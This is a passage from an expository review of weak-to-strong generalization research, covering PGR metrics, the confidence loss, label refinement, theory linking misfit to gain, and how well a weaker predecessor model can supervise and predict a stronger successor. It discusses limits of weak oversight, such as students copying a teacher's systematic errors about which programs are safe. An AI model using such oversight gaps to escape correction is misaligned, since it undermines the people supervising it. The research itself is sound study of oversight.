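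PGR can also hide how much a student could do before fine-tuning. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, even when they beat their teachers. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a teacher with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 38.5% on questions about social situations. A student with 13 billion scored 62.2% before fine-tuning, 67.0% after training on the teacher's labels, and 70.3% after training on ground truth. The student's PGR is 90%, but the same formula gives 75% for its score before fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* instead measures recovery from the student's score before fine-tuning, which gives 59%. Figures for "recovery" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

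Burns and colleagues also tried removing the teacher's errors. They trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones, rated 2000 or above. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than their training puzzles, but on the hard ones they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language examples often did well on examples of all difficulties. Correct labels for the cases a teacher can handle may therefore be enough for some tasks but not for others.

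### The confidence loss

The largest improvement came from letting the student disagree with its teacher. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from their targets. Burns and colleagues used this loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

f(x) is the student's probability that the answer in example x is correct, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction converted to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as a probability moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much f̂_t(x) counts.

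The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 0.3 chance of being correct, while the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold and so counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training therefore pushes the student to be slightly more confident in the answer, even though the teacher gave it less than an even chance of being correct. With α at zero, the target would be the teacher's 0.3.

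The researchers started α at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore first learned the task from the teacher, then gradually gave more weight to its own answers. The researchers also reset t for every batch so that exactly half of the student's probabilities were above it, because half the answers in the balanced datasets were right.

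With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. But the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and gave little or no benefit when teacher and student were close in size. Because of how it sets the threshold, it is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it can't be applied directly to written replies.

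The loss strengthens the student's confident answers whether or not they are right. It worked because the large students were usually right when they disagreed with their teachers, which the experimenters could confirm from the answer key. A predecessor without the key could sensibly use this method only if it already knew that its successor's judgment was better than its own.

Most other methods that Burns and colleagues tried had little effect. These included several ways of limiting how much training could change the student, and adding random noise to the labels. They also tried keeping only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80%. They had not tuned these methods carefully and did not rule them out.

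### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data all came from the same source. A predecessor's training data would seldom match its successor's so closely. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a radiologist who is used to one kind of scanner and misreads images from another. They trained the teacher on one kind of data, had it label a different kind, and then trained and tested the student on the second kind.

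Jeon and colleagues ran their image experiments with a pair of models that Burns and colleagues had also used. The teacher is AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the student builds on a model trained on unlabeled images. On ordinary photographs, the student beat its teacher in both studies. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, the teacher scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, a PGR of about 61%. They then corrupted the photographs in 19 different ways, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

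They also tested three datasets in which the change of setting arises naturally, and proposed their own method, RAVEN, which uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher while it learns the task. The table gives accuracies in percent, with three teachers for RAVEN.

| Images | What changes | Teacher | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
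|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite views (FMoW) | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

Plain training had an average PGR of only 1.8%. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves on the best rival that combines several teachers by 55%, but this is the relative increase in PGR, from 10.4% to 16.1%. RAVEN's accuracy is only about two points higher, and its students remain far below their ceilings. More interestingly, the student usually gave the most weight to the teacher that was most accurate on the new data, although nothing in its training identified that teacher.

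Plain training did better on text classification. With a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of seven billion, the PGR was 30% on Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers. For medical examinations, the teacher trained on questions from India and then labelled questions from the United States. A student with 70 billion parameters scored 27.6%, compared with 25.7% for its teacher and a ceiling of 36.4%. Plain training therefore does not always fail when the setting changes, but it can fail badly, and there is no obvious way to detect the failure from the teacher's labels.

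Smaller teachers can help larger students more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied pretraining, an earlier phase in which a model can learn partly from another model's predictions of the next word. Smaller teachers improved larger students on unfamiliar text and on later tasks, but every smaller teacher made a student with eight billion parameters worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on.

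### Training an assistant on weak preferences

Burns and colleagues stopped at the reward model. Jeon and colleagues went further and trained the student to write replies that a weak teacher would prefer. They then had GPT-4o judge the replies and recorded how often the student's replies won.

In one test, the teacher learned from comparisons about which replies were harmless, and supplied preferences about harmlessness. The teacher's replies won 59.8% of the time, the student's 61.5% and the ceiling model's 67.0%, for a PGR of 23%. When the teacher had learned only which replies were helpful but had to judge which were harmless, the PGR was 22%. The student in the second case had three times as many examples to learn from, which may explain why the PGR barely fell. RAVEN raised the two PGRs to 53% and 59%.

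When the subject changed more, from judging summaries to judging how human a reply sounds, PGR was 41% with plain training and 50% with RAVEN. These are some of the better results for open-ended writing, but GPT-4o's ratings are a less reliable standard than the answer to a chess puzzle, because a student could learn to write what GPT-4o rates highly.

A reward model's gains in one domain can also fail to carry over to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines this by training teachers, students and ceiling models on preferences in one domain and evaluating them where the preferences differ.

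### Refining the labels first

A strong model can also rewrite the teacher's labels before training on them, a method called label refinement. The strong model reads some of the teacher's answers as examples, answers the questions itself, and then trains on its own answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that both refinement and plain training on weak labels leave errors that more data will not remove.

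Their argument assumes that a pretrained model has several ways of answering, which they call latent concepts. A concept might be a persona, such as a helpful expert or a rude one. Aligning the model changes how often it uses each concept rather than teaching it new answers. The teacher's labels indicate which concept is wanted, but they also contain the teacher's mistakes.

Plain training then learns from both the model's original behaviour, which uses the concepts in the wrong proportions, and the teacher's labels, which contain mistakes. A mixture of the two will generally be wrong too. Refinement avoids copying the teacher's mistakes, but the strong model has to infer from the teacher's examples which concept is wanted. If it should always answer as the expert, but the examples leave it with a 10% chance of answering as the rude persona, one in ten of the refined labels will come from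 the wrong persona, however many questions the model relabels.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does reach the right answer as the data grow. It identifies the concepts in the strong student's answers and in the teacher's answers separately, then matches them. It then combines the student's versions of the concepts in the proportions found in the teacher's answers. The teacher shows which of the student's existing ways of answering to use, and the quality of the answers comes from the student.

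They tried a simple version by teaching GPT-4o mini a persona, with labels from four smaller models. They sorted the strong model's own answers into groups and trained it on the group most similar to the teachers' answers. The model learned the persona and stayed as accurate as before. Plain training made it less accurate, while refinement kept its accuracy but did not fully teach it the persona. In a separate test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak teachers through plain training. Refinement did better, but not as well as training on answers from GPT-4o.

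How well the theorem applies to real models depends on how accurate it is to treat a model as a collection of fixed concepts. Somerstep and colleagues cite other theoretical settings in which plain training provably works, and concede that their own procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They show that neither standard method is guaranteed to work in general, and that a better method may exist.

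### Results on reasoning

Later work has repeated the basic finding with smaller, openly available models on more skills. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and logic. Each model taught the next larger one, and on average the students did better than their teachers. Training one student on all eight skills worked about as well as training a separate student for each. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the students got some questions wrong that their teachers had answered correctly.

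Choosing which labels to use has made a large difference in mathematics. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to teach one with 70 billion. Plain training on GSM8K gave a PGR of only 7%. PGR rose to 99% when they had the teacher solve each question ten times and kept only the questions where enough of the ten solutions reached the same answer.

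This filtering also removed harder questions. With the strictest filter, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of one to five, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions, filtered its answers in the same way, and trained the original strong model again on both sets, which gave a PGR of 120%. With a pair of DeepSeek models, the two stages raised PGR from 51% to 90% on GSM8K and from 66% to 127% on MATH, a harder collection.

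Some of these percentages look more impressive than the underlying scores. Judging from the figures for the Llama models on GSM8K, the teacher scored about 75% and the ceiling model about 80%. The second stage added 1.2 points, or about 16 of the 1,319 test questions. These results also came from the best of several filter settings. Still, the student reached 81.5%, compared with 75.2% after plain training, a substantial gain from a teacher that scored about 75%.

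It is surprising that filtering helped so much, because Burns and colleagues gained little from it with labels of similar accuracy. But they measured confidence by the probability that the teacher gave to its answer, whereas Shi and colleagues counted how often separate chains of reasoning agreed. Filtering may also explain why the student's own answers were useful in the second stage. When Zhou and colleagues had a student relabel all its training data and trained a new version on the unfiltered results, performance fell.

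In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model to reason using reinforcement learning, then try to pass on what it learned to a larger student. In this kind of training, a model usually attempts many problems and receives a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer, which takes a lot of computation for large models. The small model's behaviour reflects both what it learned and the limits of its size, so training the student to imitate it is not enough. The researchers therefore compare the small model before and after its training. As the student works through problems in its own way, they reward it for steps that the training made the small model more likely to take. As in the concept-matching procedure, the student gets guidance from the teacher without having to copy its answers.

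Whether a weak training signal improves reasoning also depends on the model being trained. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with few examples, unreliable rewards, or rewards that the model derives from its own answers. None of these settings involves a weaker teacher, but the difficulty is related. The models that failed to generalize gave reasoning steps that did not support their final answers. Fine-tuning them on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning made generalization possible in all three settings, while fine-tuning on the same questions without the reasoning did not.

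Some recent papers described as weak-to-strong bring ground truth back into training. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge each step of an argument in biology, for example about whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. Its automatic labellers often disagree, so it uses their labels selectively, based on how much they agree on a step and on similar steps. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labels. But the labellers have access to the correct final answer, so only the labels for the steps are uncertain. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the student learns from a checker, and the teacher strengthens the parts of the checker's signal that point in the same direction as the teacher's own improvement. This may well be a good way to train a model, but its gains do not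 show how much the student would have improved with the teacher's guidance alone.

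## Why a student can do better than its teacher

A student that matched its teacher's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can do better because of what it learned during pretraining. They argue that a model able to write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the teacher's labels only have to indicate which question the student should answer, and don't have to teach it how to judge code.

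Two of their measurements fit this account. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples worked about as well on many language tasks as fine-tuning on ground truth, so the relevant knowledge was easy to bring out. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Probes trained on ground truth averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the teacher's labels before training the probe on ground truth, the average rose to 78%, so training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model.

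This explains where the right answers come from, but not why the student doesn't also learn the mistakes, given that the same labels contain both.

### Mistakes that are costly to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes if it tends to answer similar cases alike. To copy a mistake on one case, such a student would also have to give wrong answers on similar cases that the teacher labelled correctly, which would worsen its overall fit to the teacher's labels.

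Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude teacher that labels film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by looking for the same two words, but it then repeats all the teacher's mistakes and has no basis for labeling a review that contains neither word. Lang and colleagues instead used a student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences by their meaning. This student represents a review containing "horrible" in much the same way as a paraphrase without the word.

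| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error where the teacher gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

These are the student's worst results from five training runs. On negative reviews it corrected most of the teacher's mistakes, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had not labelled, an effect they call coverage expansion. On positive reviews it did slightly worse than its teacher.

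The theory links this difference to how closely the teacher's mistakes are mixed in with its correct labels. Each case has a set of neighbours, which in this experiment are paraphrases. The number c measures how well the correctly labelled cases connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, any sufficiently large set of correct answers that the student could give, making up half of the correctly labelled cases, has neighbours among more than 40% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and that doesn't disagree with its teacher too often, the bound within one class is

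student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate. If the teacher mislabels 10% of cases, the student disagrees with 10% of the labels and c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 8%. With c at zero, the bound is 20% and guarantees no improvement. Lang and colleagues measured c at about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. A more exact version of the bound, which also allows for some inconsistency between neighbours, gave maximum errors of 5% and 37%.

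The match with the observed errors is good, though it comes from one dataset and one rule. The researchers could only estimate c, because finding the worst set of cases is computationally intractable. They also needed the true labels to identify the teacher's mistakes, so a teacher could not check this condition for itself.

### Ten groups of cases

A made-up example shows what this mechanism can and cannot correct. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 similar cases, and every case in a group has the same right answer. The teacher makes 30 scattered mistakes in each of eight groups and gets every case wrong in the other two. The student must give one answer for a whole group, so it fits the labels best by choosing the teacher's most common answer in that group.

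| | Cases | Teacher's mistakes | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups with scattered mistakes | 800 | 240 | 0 |
| Two groups with systematic mistakes | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 200 |

The teacher scores 56% and the student 80%. If training on ground truth would have given 100%, the PGR is 55%. But the student has copied both of the teacher's systematic mistakes, and more labels from the same teacher would only reinforce them. If the groups were kinds of computer program and the student had to judge whether each program was safe to run, it would be reliable about eight kinds and wrong about every program of the other two.

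The teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine the student's. A teacher that made 44 scattered mistakes in every group would also score 56%, and its student would score 100%. But if the teacher were wrong on most cases in a group, say 60 of 100, the student would be wrong on all 100.

Burns and colleagues found the same dependence in trained models. They labeled science questions with a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce the labels exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than these labels. When they instead flipped correct answers at random until the labels were equally inaccurate, the student scored much higher than its labels. In another test, they put all the mistakes on the longest examples, and students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real teacher's mistakes.

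### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

In the ten groups, the student disagrees with its teacher on 24% of cases and gains 24 percentage points. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general relation of this kind for models that predict numbers. Let d be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

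d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The last term, the misfit, is how far the trained student's predictions remain from its teacher's labels. The student's error is therefore lower than its teacher's by at least that amount.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the teacher, but it makes three assumptions about the student. First, the functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable. This is true if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. Second, the true function must be in this set. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher over all cases, not just over a sample.

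The proof represents the teacher as a point outside a convex region, the student as the nearest point in that region, and the truth as a point in the region. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth can't be less than 90 degrees, because otherwise some point on the line from the student to the truth would be closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

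The ten groups satisfy all three assumptions if the student may give a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The student fits the labels most closely by giving the average label in each group, which is 0.7 in eight groups and 0 in two. The teacher's error is 0.44 and the misfit is 0.168. The student's error is 0.272, which is exactly the teacher's error minus the misfit.

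A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows. In tests on predicting properties of molecules, gain and misfit were roughly equal, but the extra terms still mattered. In predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the student's error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit with all eight teachers, by between 0.04 and 0.17 on errors of about 1.1. Even so, the most accurate student was the one for which the teacher's error minus the misfit was smallest.

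*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to a broad family of loss functions that includes cross-entropy for classification. It also partly relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted combination of k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

A teacher can measure its disagreement with the student, called misfit, without an answer key, but it can't tell from misfit alone whether the student is better or worse than itself. Calculating the student's improvement from misfit requires assuming that the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the more capable one did the teaching, the misfit matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. The same happened when they gave both models very little data to pretrain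 on, because the larger network then learned worse representations than the smaller one.

The amount of disagreement between student and teacher also limits how much the student can improve on the teacher. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for classification that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most C√D, where C is a constant and D is their disagreement, measured by how far apart their probabilities are. Training works by reducing D, and the smaller D gets, the less the student can improve on its teacher.

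None of this guarantees that the student reaches the truth. Somerstep and colleagues found that plain training leaves a lasting error, which is compatible with Charikar and colleagues' theorem. The two groups of systematic mistakes show this, because the student gains 24 points and then stops improving.

Yao and colleagues also study calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. They prove that the student's calibration error must be close to the teacher's when their disagreement, D, is small. For a yes-or-no question with D at 0.01, the two errors can differ by at most about 10 percentage points, so a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will be badly calibrated too. In experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models judging which replies were harmless, larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the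 teacher grew, the student's accuracy improved, but its calibration error first fell and then rose. A predecessor that planned to rely on its successor only when the successor was confident would need to know how well calibrated the successor was, as well as how accurate.

### Learning what the teacher cannot see

The student in the ten groups improves by averaging out mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a different process, in which a student learns to use evidence that its teacher cannot use. One example is recognizing a dog in a photograph. The face is an easy signal, while the tail is a hard one because it takes up little of the picture. A teacher that recognizes only faces will still correctly label photographs that show both. A student that is able to learn about tails can learn from these photographs that a tail indicates a dog, and can later recognize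 a dog whose face is out of the picture.

Oh and colleagues prove that this can happen with a linear network as teacher and a two-layer nonlinear network as student, both trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps. In their simulation, 40% of examples contained only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The teacher could only guess on the hard ones, and scored 85%. The student's results depended on how many labels it received:

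- With 75 labels, the student memorized them and scored about the same as its teacher.
- With 2,000 labels, it overtook the teacher.
- With 20,000 labels, it became almost perfect early in training, before it had fitted the teacher's wrong labels. As training continued it fitted those too, and its accuracy fell.

The researchers prove that the early success occurs but only observe the later decline. They saw a weaker version of the pattern with pairs of handwritten digits, some of which they had made almost invisible. The student scored 1.4 points below its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000, and 0.7 points above with 2,500. Repeated runs varied by about as much as these differences, so the results support the pattern only weakly.

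### Whether a strong enough student becomes a mimic

Abram Demski, in a November 2025 post also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that the effect must eventually break down. A Bayesian might expect a strong model to include the weak model among its hypotheses. Each label would then be evidence for the hypothesis "answer as the teacher would", and with enough labels that hypothesis would become the most probable. On this view it is odd that weak-to-strong training works because the student can't fit its data, since Bayesian methods normally do best when some hypothesis fits well.

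Demski gives a reason why a student somewhat stronger than its teacher may still be unable to imitate it. Suppose the teacher is undecided about whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If we draw each label separately from the teacher's predictions, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin. A student may have both of the teacher's theories and many others, but no theory of a fair coin. A commenter objected that this teacher would really produce all heads or all tails, and Demski calls the separate draws a drastic simplification. It is easier to accept his comparison with video games, where a modern computer must be much more powerful than an old console to emulate it faithfully.

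A powerful enough student, however, will copy the teacher's errors too. In the example of the ten groups, it would no longer have to give the same answer to every case in a group. It could learn which 30 cases the teacher gets wrong in each of the eight groups, and its score would then fall from 80% to 56%.

Demski draws a second conclusion from the idea that the teacher elicits what pretraining put into the student. If the student learns to act like the closest thing in its pretraining data, it should do no better than roughly the best performance in those data, which in many fields is the best human performance. It should also generalize only to the kinds of case the data cover. He allows that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, seem to have useful tendencies that don't come from the data, and that these might take a student past those limits. But anyone who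 relied on these tendencies would be relying on patterns that need not resemble human ones.

The evidence so far suggests that making a student larger does not make it mimic its teacher more closely. Burns and colleagues found that, among the OpenAI models they tested, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them and the researchers did not stop training early. Other studies of one model learning from another have also found that the student has difficulty matching its teacher's predictions.

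This is consistent with Demski's claim, which is about a very strong student and a very large number of labels, whereas the students in these experiments trained briefly on limited data. Burns and colleagues themselves expect that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, which also assumes a student flexible enough to represent the teacher. The inequality of Charikar and colleagues applies to a student with unlimited data, and it still guarantees a gain whenever the student can't match the labels.

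Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when imitation becomes easy. They added the teacher's answer to every prompt and asked what the student thought, so the student could imitate its teacher by repeating that answer. With plain training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05, though it varied greatly between tasks. The result supports Demski's mechanism, but because the students were no larger than before, it suggests that the ease of predicting the teacher matters more than the student's size. A larger student would mimic its teacher more only if its size made the teacher easier to predict, which apparently did not happen in these experiments.

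Demski proposes a training target that would not become mimicry in the limit, in which the student treats each label as virtual evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update on a statement sets its probability to 1, whereas an update on virtual evidence only multiplies its odds by some factor. Doubling odds of 2 to 1, for instance, raises the probability from 67% to 80%. The student could make larger updates on labels that are more likely to be right. Doubling the odds for every label would still end in mimicry, only more slowly, so Demski adds that the total influence of all the labels must be bounded. For example, the first label might multiply the odds of a hypothesis by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root of 2, and so on. Together, the labels could then never multiply the odds by more than 4, however many there were.

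The bound would represent how much we think the teacher knows. This gives training a clearer aim than it has in current practice, where the student improves because it fails at the task it is trained to do. But Demski hasn't defined how to measure a label's influence, and he says he wrote the formal parts in a hurry. Someone also has to choose the bound, and if it is too low, the labels can't correct a student that starts with badly wrong assumptions about the task. Demski also doesn't expect the method to help with superhuman performance or unfamiliar situations.

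### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the problem they are meant to model, and call the first imitation saliency. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people then label its training data, "say what a person would say" may be as easy for it to learn as "say what is true". The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the output of small language models. Their difficulty in copying a teacher's mistakes may therefore be specific to this setup, and the theories above depend on that difficulty.

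Demski points out that the same problem could arise between two AI systems. If a strong model's pretraining data include a lot of text from the weak model that later supervises it, the strong model will already be able to imitate its teacher. As AI-written text becomes more common, this becomes more likely for a successor trained on its predecessor's output.

The second concern is pretraining leakage, meaning that the student may have already seen the desired performance in its pretraining data. Simple science questions like those in one of the language datasets almost certainly appeared, in some form, in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 family, so the teacher only had to elicit answers that people had already written down. Nobody can write down superhuman answers in advance, so a superhuman model would have to learn them less directly, and a teacher might find that knowledge harder to elicit.

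As a partial reply, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment without such leakage. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels, so they had never seen an example of the classification task. The researchers kept these networks fixed, trained only a linear classifier on top of each with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested on another 10,000.

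| Student | Teacher | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly did better than AlexNet, so a weak teacher can elicit an ability that the student never saw anyone demonstrate. But people can easily name what is in a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher could elicit knowledge that no person has. It was also hard for these students to imitate AlexNet's mistakes, because they could adjust only one linear layer while the rest of the network stayed fixed. The students in Charikar and colleagues' theorem are restricted in a similar way.

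## Whether the teacher faces an unpredictable successor

An agent needs Vingean reflection only if it cannot predict what its successor will do. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the closest measure of this is what Burns and colleagues call student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the student gives the same answer as its teacher. A teacher that knew nothing about its student except the labels it had supplied would probably predict that the student would give the same answers as the teacher, and agreement measures how often that prediction would be right.

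### How often students agreed with their teachers

With plain training, agreement between student and teacher was high on every task and for every size of model, and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. In those cases the teacher could have predicted the student's answers better than it could answer the questions. Larger students agreed with the teacher less on the language tasks, the chess puzzles and reward modelling, especially on questions the teacher had got wrong.

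The confidence loss, which lets a student keep answers it is confident in, further reduced agreement between student and teacher, mainly because students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes. In a handful of the settings where it worked best, students agreed with the ground truth, which they had never seen, more often than with their teachers' labels.

A made-up example shows how these figures fit together. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 600 right.

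| | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees where the teacher is right (of 600) | 540 | 570 |
| Student agrees where the teacher is wrong (of 400) | 220 | 160 |
| Agreement overall | 76% | 73% |
| Student's accuracy | 72% | 81% |

When the teacher is right, agreeing with it means being right. When it is wrong and there are only two answers, agreeing with it means being wrong. If w is the teacher's accuracy and m is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats, then

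agreement − student's accuracy = (1 − w)(2m − 1)

Agreement is therefore lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of its teacher's mistakes. In that case, a teacher that predicted the student would give the same answers as it did would mispredict the student on most of the questions the teacher got wrong.

Two unrelated models will also agree on many questions because both are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity between models by how far their agreement exceeds this chance level. In the plain-training example, chance alone would give 54% agreement, so the student resembles its teacher far more than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would. The chance level rises as the student becomes more accurate, provided the teacher is right more than half the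 time. If larger students had been more accurate and their mistakes had been unrelated to the teacher's, agreement would therefore have risen with student size, but Burns and colleagues saw it fall.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. But when they compared popular models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier result, which kept a teacher fixed and made its students larger. The similarity suggests that a capable predecessor might find a capable successor easier to predict than the original experiments imply, partly because they would make similar mistakes.

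### Two possible answers, or one move

A teacher could not fully predict a student that scores higher than it does. This meets the first of the four conditions, but only minimally.

Each question in the language tasks has two possible answers, so knowing that the student will disagree with the teacher is enough to know the student's answer. The teacher's probabilities also give a reasonable guide to where disagreement is likely, because Burns and colleagues found that they were typically well calibrated. When a teacher gives its answers a 55% chance of being correct, a student that is always right should disagree with 45% of them. The student's answer also doesn't change the next question.

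A chess puzzle offers more options, but Burns and colleagues scored only the first move, even when a puzzle took several to solve. In a whole game, each move changes the position from which the next is chosen, so someone who fails to foresee one move will soon be thinking about positions that never arise. A research plan is harder still to foresee, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and a predecessor may be unable even to list the options its successor will consider. Burns and colleagues would like to see their work extended to complicated generative tasks. Jeon and colleagues' students wrote whole replies, which is closer to such tasks than choosing between "correct" and "incorrect".

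A study with a different purpose shows how much the length of a task matters. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the computation needed for reasoning by letting a small model write most of a large model's answer. Both models belonged to the DeepSeek R1 family, with 32 billion parameters in the large one and 1.5 billion in the small one. The researchers took the large model's answers to about two thousand questions. At each point in an answer, they gave the small model the text so far and compared its choice of next token (a word or part of a word) with the large model's.

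| Type of question | Tokens on which the small model differed | Tokens on which the difference changed the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Other questions | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

For the last column, the large model finished the sentence from each of the two tokens, and a third model judged whether the two versions differed in substance. The small model matched 89% of the large model's tokens, but when the two worked separately on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, they gave different final answers to 45% of the questions, and the small model's accuracy was just over a fifth of the large model's.

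Small differences accumulate. If changes of meaning occurred independently at the average rate, the small model would have less than a 1% chance of producing 100 tokens without one. It matched the large model so often in the first test because the test returned it to the large model's text after every token. A predecessor that has to decide beforehand can't be corrected this way, because its successor has not yet written the text.

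This small model had also learned to reason by training on a larger model's responses, so an ordinary weaker model would probably match a stronger one less often. But where a difference between the models changed the meaning, the small model's probabilities were, by a standard measure, 3.8 times as spread out over the possible tokens on average as elsewhere. A weaker model may therefore be able to tell roughly where its predictions of a stronger model will fail, even when it cannot tell what the stronger model will do there.

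### Predicting how another model behaves

Agreement measures only whether two models give the same answer. Other studies test prediction directly by having one model forecast what another will do, but none of those below has a teacher forecast its own student's answers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five mid-sized models predict the answers of 18 others, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The predictor received a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the other model's yes-or-no answer. It then predicted that model's answer to a second case that differed in at most two features. It made each prediction once without the other model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets.

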